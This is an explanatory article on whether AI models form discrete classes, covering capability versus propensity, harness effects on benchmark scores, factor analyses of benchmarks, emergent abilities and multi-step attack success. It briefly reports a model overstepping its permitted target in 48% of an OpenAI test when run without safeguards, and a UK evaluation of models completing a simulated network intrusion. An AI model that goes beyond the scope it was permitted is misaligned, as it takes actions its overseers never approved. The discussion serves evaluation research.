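# How AI models differ in capability and safety, and whether they form discrete classes

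## What would it mean for AI models to fall into classes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models differ in what they can do and in how safely they behave. Some solve research problems in mathematics while others struggle with school algebra, and some keep to the task a user gives them while others overstep it. Developers and regulators often deal with these differences by sorting models into classes. Several developers assign their models to safety levels, each with required safeguards, and some laws attach duties to models above a certain size. These classes may reflect divisions that exist among the models, or only divisions that somebody found convenient. Determining which requires knowing what a class of models would look like.

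A model consists of its parameters, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and its architecture, which determines how those numbers are used to turn an input into an output. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an origin, such as the same training data or base model. Meta's Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, for example, belong to the same family. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

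A model's profile is its list of scores across many benchmarks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) on four abilities and a task that demands levels (0, 4, 1, 0) on the same scales. The model exceeds the demands on three scales but fails because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the model has level 2. The profiles measured in the paper have 18 numbers, most of them for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or for branches of knowledge such as the natural sciences.

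Eighteen scores place a model at a point in an eighteen-dimensional space, just as two numbers place a point on a sheet of graph paper. Models with similar scores lie close together, so asking whether models fall into classes means asking whether the points form separate clusters. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compares a benchmark to an X-ray, which flattens a solid body into a picture. Two models can match on every benchmark run so far and still differ greatly in something no benchmark measures. Any claim about whether models cluster therefore applies only to the chosen scores.

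### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A profile contains different kinds of numbers. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability from its propensity. Capability is what the model achieves when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it could act in several ways.

Suppose a hospital asks two models to draw up the night rota. When the staff list leaves out ages, both find the best rota equally often. When the list includes ages, the first model's rotas stay as good as before, and the second model starts to load the worst shifts onto the youngest nurses. The two models are equal in capability and differ in propensity. (The case adapts one from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.)

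Now the hospital installs a program that rejects any rota with such a skew. The second model still has its tendency, but the nurses no longer suffer from it. The program is a safeguard, meaning a measure around a model that reduces harm without changing what the model can do. Limits on who may use a model and security that stops thieves from copying it are also safeguards. Training a model to refuse certain requests is not, because it changes the model's parameters and with them its propensity.

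To describe a model itself, a test must separate the model's propensities from the effect of its safeguards. OpenAI published one such test when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The 48% measures Sol's propensity, not how often it overstepped for customers, who used it with the safeguards on. OpenAI ran this test on its own models, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence.

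Capability and propensity also differ in their mathematics. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, gives the chance that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ passes an item of difficulty $b$ as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises around $b$. More ability always helps. For a propensity this is often false, as one item from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues makes clear. It offers a choice of \$10 for certain, \$30 with a probability of 50%, or \$500 with a probability of 1%. The average payoffs are \$10, \$15 and \$5, so a model that shuns all risk picks wrongly and so does a reckless one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two curves:

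$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's position on the propensity, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak, midway between the limits, equals 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability. We can therefore rank models from worse to better on a capability axis, but which position is good on a propensity axis depends on the task.

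Models differ in these positions when nobody steers them. On a scale of risk aversion with levels from −3 to +3, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found Llama 3.2 at −2.79, strongly drawn to risk, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 at 1.10. The positions also help slightly with prediction. The team trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first using only the question's demands on capability and then adding its demands on propensity. Across six existing benchmarks, each held out in turn, adding propensity improved the predictions by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The team expects propensities to matter more when models act over long periods or among other agents, but has not yet tested this.

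The tests are still coarse. The battery from Romero and colleagues covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. One language model wrote the test items and a second rated them. The rater's interval matched the intended one exactly for 30.5% of the items, and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. These figures describe the items, not any model's score, but they are a reason to distrust small differences between models on such a scale.

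### A score belongs to a model and its set-up

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues induced most of the propensities they measured. They used system prompts, standing instructions that precede the user's words, to ask twelve models for each tendency at seven levels. For most combinations of model and propensity, the requested level and the measured position correlated at 0.9 or higher. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout, so one model can occupy many points on a propensity axis, depending on a few lines of text.

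Capability scores also depend on the test set-up, and changing it sometimes shifts a score by more than the gap between rival models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. Its score compares the player's efficiency with that of humans. On 3 September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, released two results for GPT-6 Astra, each from a different harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, as OpenAI designed its models to work.

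The two headline figures also differ in how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the other, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the difference. Across six effort settings, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the other.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the gap between models. After the launch, Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra leads by 55 points, not 92. The article's headline, however, overstates the harness's role. In July, OpenAI had given Sol much the same two features, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the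 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, and Astra's results come from a different set of games. Still, if the harness explained the whole difference, one would expect Sol to have scored much higher.

If capability means what a model can do at its best, Astra's higher score is the better estimate. That score is also more relevant to misuse, since a capable attacker will pick the better set-up too. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different developers, because it tests them all under the same conditions. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can switch on as fair, but rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

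*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI model" as the trained parameters and their architecture. An "AI system" is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. By these criteria, a stored system prompt, a database that the model consults and a harness all belong to the system. The two ARC-AGI-3 results therefore describe the same model in two different systems. The distinction has already had consequences in court. The paper cites a Chinese case in which judges convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over obscene material, on the ground that components of the application, not the underlying model, had elicited it.

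The choice of questions matters in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues report that one Llama model answered 62% of a set of natural-science questions correctly. If they had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, although the model would have been no worse at science. They avoid this problem by estimating the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, 4.3 in this case, which does not depend on how many hard questions the set contains. Most public scores are raw percentages, which do depend on the mix of questions.

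### Three ways the points could lie

In this invented example, six models, A to F, ran in the same set-up and each received two scores out of 100. The first score measures skill at writing software (a capability), and the second measures how reliably the model keeps within its task (a propensity).

| Model | Clusters with a gap | Continuum | Continuum with a line at 50 for software |
|---|---|---|---|
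| A | 20, 30 | 20, 30 | 20, 30 (below) |
| B | 24, 27 | 32, 41 | 32, 41 (below) |
| C | 22, 34 | 44, 50 | 44, 50 (below) |
| D | 78, 81 | 56, 61 | 56, 61 (above) |
| E | 82, 76 | 68, 70 | 68, 70 (above) |
| F | 80, 84 | 80, 82 | 80, 82 (above) |

If the models form clusters, A, B and C are within a few points of one another, and so are D, E and F. The two groups are more than 40 points apart on each score, with no models in between. The two classes can be identified from the scores alone, without assuming beforehand that classes exist.

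Large differences between models are not evidence of classes. If the models form a continuum, F is still far better than A, but no two neighboring models differ by more than 12 points, and there is no natural place to divide them.

The last column has the same scores as the continuum, but somebody, perhaps a regulator, has ruled that models scoring 50 or more for software need extra security. The ruling separates C from D, whose software scores are 12 points apart, and groups C with A, whose scores are 24 points apart. Such a ruling can be reasonable, just as countries set a voting age without supposing that people change on their eighteenth birthday. A line can be well or badly placed for its purpose, and someone with a different purpose would draw it elsewhere.

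Only the clusters contain discrete classes, meaning groups separated by a gap or a difference in structure. Groups can differ in structure without a gap between them. If reliability rose with skill in one group of models and fell with skill in another, the two groups could overlap and still be distinct. A gap can also appear where there are no classes, because developers may have released no middling models that year, or somebody may have tested A, B and C on one harness and D, E and F on another. Astra's score moved 36 points between harnesses at the same effort, so a table that mixes harnesses could make a continuum look like clusters. Six models are too few to show whether classes exist, which would take statistical tests on many more.

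### Elements and weeds

Philosophers call the strongest sort of class a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and supports inference from known members to new ones. The chemical elements are the standard example. An atom with six protons is carbon and one with seven is nitrogen, and there can be no atom in between because protons come in whole numbers. The number of protons also governs many other properties, so a chemist who identifies a sample as pure gold can tell without further tests roughly how dense it is, at what temperature it melts and that it will not rust.

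A weed, by contrast, is a plant that grows where someone does not want it. The word is useful to gardeners, but dandelions and bindweed share little beyond being unwanted, and a poppy is a weed in a wheat field but not in a park. Someone told that an unfamiliar plant is a weed learns that the gardener does not want it, but not whether it is poisonous or how deep its roots go. Philosophers disagree about what exactly makes a natural kind, and many groupings fall between gold and weeds.

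The difference matters most for abilities nobody has tested yet. Suppose D can break into a poorly defended server, A and B cannot, and no one has tested C. If the models form clusters, and whatever separates the clusters also governs this skill, C will very probably fail as A and B did. On the continuum with a line, C has the same label as A and B, but its scores are closer to D's than to A's. An official who relied on the label would expect C to fail and might skip the test. The scores are a better guide, and they suggest that C may come close to succeeding.

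## How much of the difference in capability between models is one general level?

The 18 or 40 scores in a model's profile may be largely redundant. If the models that do best at mathematics are mostly the ones that do best at coding and at reading charts, a single number per model could replace most of the profile. A single number would not work if the skills vary independently, because two models with the same average could be good at different things. Most of the evidence on which is closer to the truth comes from two statistical methods, principal component analysis and factor analysis.

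### Shrinking a table of scores

Suppose four models take three tests, with these invented results.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Q | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| S | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces correlated scores with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation. It begins by subtracting each test's average, which is 50 in all three columns. P's scores become −20, −30 and −40, and S's become 40, 30 and 20. Squaring all twelve deviations and adding the squares gives 6,800, a measure of how much the models differ in total.

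PCA then finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. Larger weights would always spread the models further apart, so PCA requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. In this table the best weights are equal, about 0.58 for each test. P's weighted sum is 0.58 × (−20 − 30 − 40), or about −52, and the sums for Q, R and S are about −17, 17 and 52. The squares of these four numbers, before rounding, add up to 6,000. This weighted sum, the first component, accounts for 6,000 of the 6,800 units of variation, or 88%.

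The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Its weights here are 0.71 for coding, 0 for mathematics and −0.71 for images. P and S, which do relatively better at coding, have positive values on it, while Q and R have negative ones. It accounts for the other 12% of the variation, leaving nothing for a third component. Someone who knew only S's value on the first component would guess 80 on every test, which is roughly right, and adding the second value would let them recover S's scores exactly.

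PCA summarizes whatever variation a table contains, including measurement error. Factor analysis instead assumes that each score is the result of one or more latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that several tests share, plus a part specific to that test. The latent variables are also called factors, and the number that links a factor to a test is the test's loading on that factor.

Four models are too few for this method, so suppose a hundred models took the same tests. Coding correlates with mathematics at 0.72 and with images at 0.63, and mathematics correlates with images at 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If a single factor explains all these correlations, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The square of coding's loading is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives loadings of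 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for images. A squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, so this factor explains 81%, 64% and 49% of the variation in the three tests, or 65% on average. With more tests, one factor usually cannot reproduce every correlation, and researchers use the size of the misfit to judge whether they need more factors.

Random scores also produce components by chance, so researchers often run a parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on tables of random numbers with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one. They keep only the components of the real scores that are larger than the random ones. A general factor is a single factor that explains why models that are good at one test tend to be good at others. Charles Spearman proposed such a factor for human intelligence in 1904.

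### One number for every model

Both methods work best on a full table, but hardly any model has taken every test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of what a full table would contain. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single capability score that the research institute Epoch AI publishes for each model. It predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

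$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, applied here to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

Only the difference between capability and difficulty counts, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would change no prediction. To pin the scale down, Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, a set of commonsense language puzzles named WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale the GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

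$$\sigma(1 \times (1.60 - 0)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.60}} \approx 0.83.$$

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%, only ten points more. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 5% and GPT-5 54%. Each benchmark separates models well only near its own difficulty, and the index joins many such short stretches into one long scale. (The published ECI uses a rescaled version, so its numbers look different.)

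The fitting procedure gives every model one capability score, whether or not one number is enough to describe the model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot really capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The way to test the capability score is to check how well it predicts benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account on average for 81% of the variation in the actual scores.

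The index also agrees with a different kind of measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task typically takes people. Capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark, so averaging over many benchmarks clearly improves the agreement. However, capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date, so they would agree to some extent even if they were otherwise unrelated.

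### Why studies find different numbers of factors

The simplest evidence for a general factor comes from comparing rankings. Epoch AI ranked models on each of 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79. (Epoch AI's account of the method lists these two figures the other way round and counts 15 benchmarks, so the contrast between them deserves little weight.)

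*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. A parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for more than half of the variance in each benchmark's scores.

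Earlier studies reached different conclusions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that capability has several parts. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second method gave similar results.

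Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed test results from 591 models. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they tried to group the tests by categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

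*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the test scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and was close to an average of all the tests. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and Ruan and colleagues interpreted the second and third as reasoning and programming.

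These results conflict less than they seem to. One study can report three factors and another a dominant component even if, in both, models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models and tests, and Ruan and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis depends heavily on that choice.

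Burnell and colleagues analyzed a mix of models trained only to predict text and models further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on the language modeling factor (−0.50), so a collection containing both kinds will differ along more than one dimension. Ruan and colleagues left instruction-trained models out of their main analysis.

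The choice of models can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared a mathematics benchmark with the reasoning benchmark MuSR, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for models that anyone can download. The rank correlation was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 among 188 of the better-known ones. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mostly to model size, since larger models generally do better on both tests and the full table covers a different mix of sizes. Size can't be the whole explanation, because after they adjusted for it the correlation was still 0.32 in the full table and −0.63 among the 188 models.

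The choice of tests has similar effects. Two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Including both in a table counts much of the same information twice and tilts the first component toward it. The level of detail in the scores also matters. On a benchmark that tests calls to outside software, the second component accounted for 26% of the variation in category averages but only 5% of the variation in results on individual questions.

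Comparing models released over many years raises correlations further. Among children aged 6 to 18, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but among ten-year-olds the link largely disappears. Epoch AI's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. A reading benchmark in the same comparison covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from the others.

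A general factor can therefore dominate a broad collection of models and still say less about the strongest ones. Sha and Zhao measure how evenly the variation spreads over the components with an effective dimensionality,

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of variation that component $i$ holds. If one component holds everything, ED is 1, and if $K$ components hold equal shares, it is $K$. The invented table above, with shares of 88% and 12%, has an ED of about 1.26. For the leaderboard's six benchmarks the figure is 1.7.

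Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by average score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500 neighboring models. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Some spread is unavoidable within each group, because when models have similar averages, those that score higher on one test score lower on another. This is also true in the upper middle, so it does not explain the rise at the top. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models differ more because their developers trained them with different aims.

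### What the general level leaves out

The ECI's prediction errors support the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

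Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for a pattern in these remaining differences by applying PCA to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variation in the data, and all the weights shown for it are positive, as expected of a general level. The second component contrasts two groups of tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on second component |
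|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model has a high value on this component if, relative to its general level, it is good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belong to Claude models and the five lowest to OpenAI models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness." Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's focus on coding and similar work. Seven benchmarks are too few to establish whether models in one family share the same overall profile of strengths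 and weaknesses.

The evidence for this component is weak, because in a parallel analysis it was barely larger than what random numbers produce. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. If those models often came from the same developer as the model with the missing score, the estimates may have made each developer's models look more alike than they are.

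A four-axis version of the index, which appeared in September 2026, replaces the single capability $C_m$ with four skills and gives each benchmark its own weights for them. The axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long multi-step tasks, and older question-answering tests. The four axes predict left-out scores far better than one axis does, but part of that advantage probably comes from including human test-takers, who range from average people to committees of experts. Some puzzles are easy for most people but hard for models, while difficult science questions are easier for models than for most people. One axis cannot fit both patterns, even if it would fit models alone well enough.

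The data are also too thin to determine the axes by themselves. Only 6% of the table has scores, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. The runs agreed on one set only after two assumptions were added: experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every skill, and each new release in a model family probably improves on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on those axes. The index describes reasonably well where models are strong and weak, but it is poor evidence that models have exactly four abilities.

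A stricter test of a component is whether it appears again in a different set of models. Sha and Zhao tested this with 153 models on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks. Eight components were larger than chance would produce. They then randomly split the models into two halves, fifty times, and compared the components from each half. The first component matched well, with an average correlation of 0.86, and the second moderately, at 0.69. From the third onward, the correlations were below 0.5. These results come from one coding benchmark and may not hold for tables that cover many skills, but they suggest that exceeding chance is weak evidence for a component, and Claudiness barely exceeds it.

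### One deep ability or many separate ones

Even a very strong general factor does not explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once.

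A test of a skill unlike anything in the models' training could distinguish the two worlds. In the deep world, the models' ranking on the new test should match their general ranking. In the contingent world, the results should have little to do with general level until developers start training for the skill. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure that a test is new to them. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models score poorly on them, which would bias the sample of tests.

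Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this experiment. They adapted three psychological tests for people, in which the model completes a grid of patterns with a missing cell, searches boxes for hidden tokens, or sorts cards by a rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. But when the models saw the pattern grids as images, their scores on the grids correlated with that average at only 0.09, which fits the contingent view better.

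Neither figure is decisive. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The tests also may not have been new to the models, since pattern-grid puzzles have been in use since 1938.

The history of mathematics scores gives the contingent view firmer support. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate how high the best models score on six benchmarks for a given training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It then checked whether estimates from earlier models held for later ones. They held closely on four benchmarks, but later models kept exceeding them in mathematics. If developers had found a way to get more general ability out of the same compute, the other scores should have risen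 as well. Better training for mathematics in particular would produce this pattern.

Claudiness supports the same conclusion, though Epoch AI calls it weak evidence. Anthropic made its models excellent at working on a computer, but this did not make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' spending on specialized training data, which would be harder to explain if one kind of training improved everything. Still, that spending does not rule out a good deal of transfer between skills. Early language models learned mostly from ordinary web text and still beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Most likely, broad training raises most skills together, and further gains in a particular skill often need work aimed at that skill.

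### Is the general factor an ability?

The general factor may not be the machine counterpart of intelligence. Kearns argues that it lacks what psychologists call construct validity, because it mostly reflects model size rather than the thing it is supposed to measure. In an analysis of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors together explained. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

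Kearns then built a model of the scores in which size acts on the factors directly and S-shaped curves replace straight lines. The dominant factor split up, and the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion.

The results do not fully support that conclusion. Kearns also tried the S-shaped curves without adding size, and the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. The change of curve split the factor, and adding size had little effect. Size also does not explain most of the agreement between tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. Models of equal size may differ in the amount and quality of their training data, which could make some of them better on all the tasks.

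Another part of the criticism is stronger. Showing that models have a separate ability in physics requires their scores on physics tests to correlate more with one another than with their scores in other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, Sha and Zhao found an average correlation of 0.95 between subjects, and a correlation of 0.99 between mathematics and physics. Those scores give no reason to infer a physics ability separate from doing well on MMLU-Pro overall.

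Factors also describe differences between models, not what happens inside any one model. If every model could spell perfectly, spelling would still be an ability, but it would contribute nothing to any factor. It is safest to treat the general factor as a good summary of how a particular set of models differs on a particular set of tests.

### An order without divisions

Models can be ordered by a general level of capability, but that order is less firm than a single ranking suggests. Sha and Zhao re-ranked the Open LLM Leaderboard 10,000 times with random weights for its six benchmarks, and the top model changed in 38% of trials. The model that ranks first when all six benchmarks count equally ranks 441st in mathematics.

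Even a perfectly firm order would not show that models fall into classes. In the invented table, the models are evenly spaced on the first component, at about −52, −17, 17 and 52. If P and Q were both at −38.7 and R and S both at 38.7, with their values on the second component unchanged, the models would form two groups with a wide gap between them. The squares would still add up to 6,000, and the first component would still hold 88% of the variation. Finding a gap requires looking at where the models lie along the component.

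Ho and colleagues list the estimated capabilities of 17 notable models, from Claude 2.0 at 1.40 to GPT-5 at 2.65. The widest gap between adjacent models is 0.20, between Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, and most gaps are below 0.10. The listed models don't fall into obvious groups, but they are only a selection, so models in general could still form clusters.

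## Do capabilities arrive gradually or in jumps?

The way capabilities develop could sort models into classes. If a skill stays at zero while developers make their models larger and better, and then appears all at once, some models will have it and others won't, with none in between. If the skill instead grows a little with every improvement, the models form a continuum. A skill can also have a kink, where it stays flat for a while and then starts to climb gradually. This leaves no gap between models, because their skill can be at any level along the slope.

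### Emergent abilities and the metric objection

The debate over jumps in language models took shape in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extending the trend among the smaller models would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected its architecture was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar architecture and about eight times the compute.

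The threshold for an ability varied between models. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations to do arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with a fifth as many. Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance but GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. They suggest that PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the chance $p$ of getting one digit right rises smoothly with model size, and a five-digit sum counts as correct only if all five digits are right. If the digits are independent, the score is $p^5$. Models with $p$ at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 score 3%, 33% and 77%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough. If researchers count wrong digits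 instead, the same models average 2.5, 1 and 0.25 errors, which looks like steady progress.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jumps in GPT-3 models' abilities depend on how answers are scored. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jump in arithmetic became a smooth curve. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models got some sums exactly right. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

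Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their tasks, a continuous measure of error improved among small models whose accuracy was still at chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a string of digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, and that LaMDA's jumps on such tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the options are from the right answer.

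### Thirty-two steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires many successes in a row, such as breaking into a computer network. If a task has 32 independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^{32}$. On average, it completes $p + p^2 + \dots + p^{32}$ steps before its first failure.

| Success per step | Average steps before first failure | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of completing at least once in ten attempts |
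|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |

The average number of steps rises by about seven and then by eight, while the chance of completing the task rises more than fivefold and then nearly threefold. Someone tracking only the average would see steady progress and could be surprised by how quickly complete attacks became common.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint of it, meaning a version saved at a different point in training, did so in 6 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these rates would correspond to success rates per step of 96.3% and 98.4%.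 About two percentage points per step would then be enough to double the rate of complete attacks. (With ten attempts each, chance alone could also produce a difference of this size.)

Completing the attack matters most for harm, because an attacker who controls the whole network can do far more damage than one who is stuck halfway. A partial break-in can still expose passwords or files. As the last column of the table shows, even a model that rarely completes the attack in a single attempt can be useful to someone who can make ten attempts unnoticed.

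However, the steps of a real attack are not independent. A completion rate of 30% could also come from 31 steps that always work and one that works 30% of the time. A model that became fully reliable at that step would go from 30% to 100% without improving at any other. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps is ambiguous for the same reason. It implies that about 21% of attempts succeed if the steps are equally difficult and independent, but none would succeed if every attempt stopped at the same obstacle after step 16.

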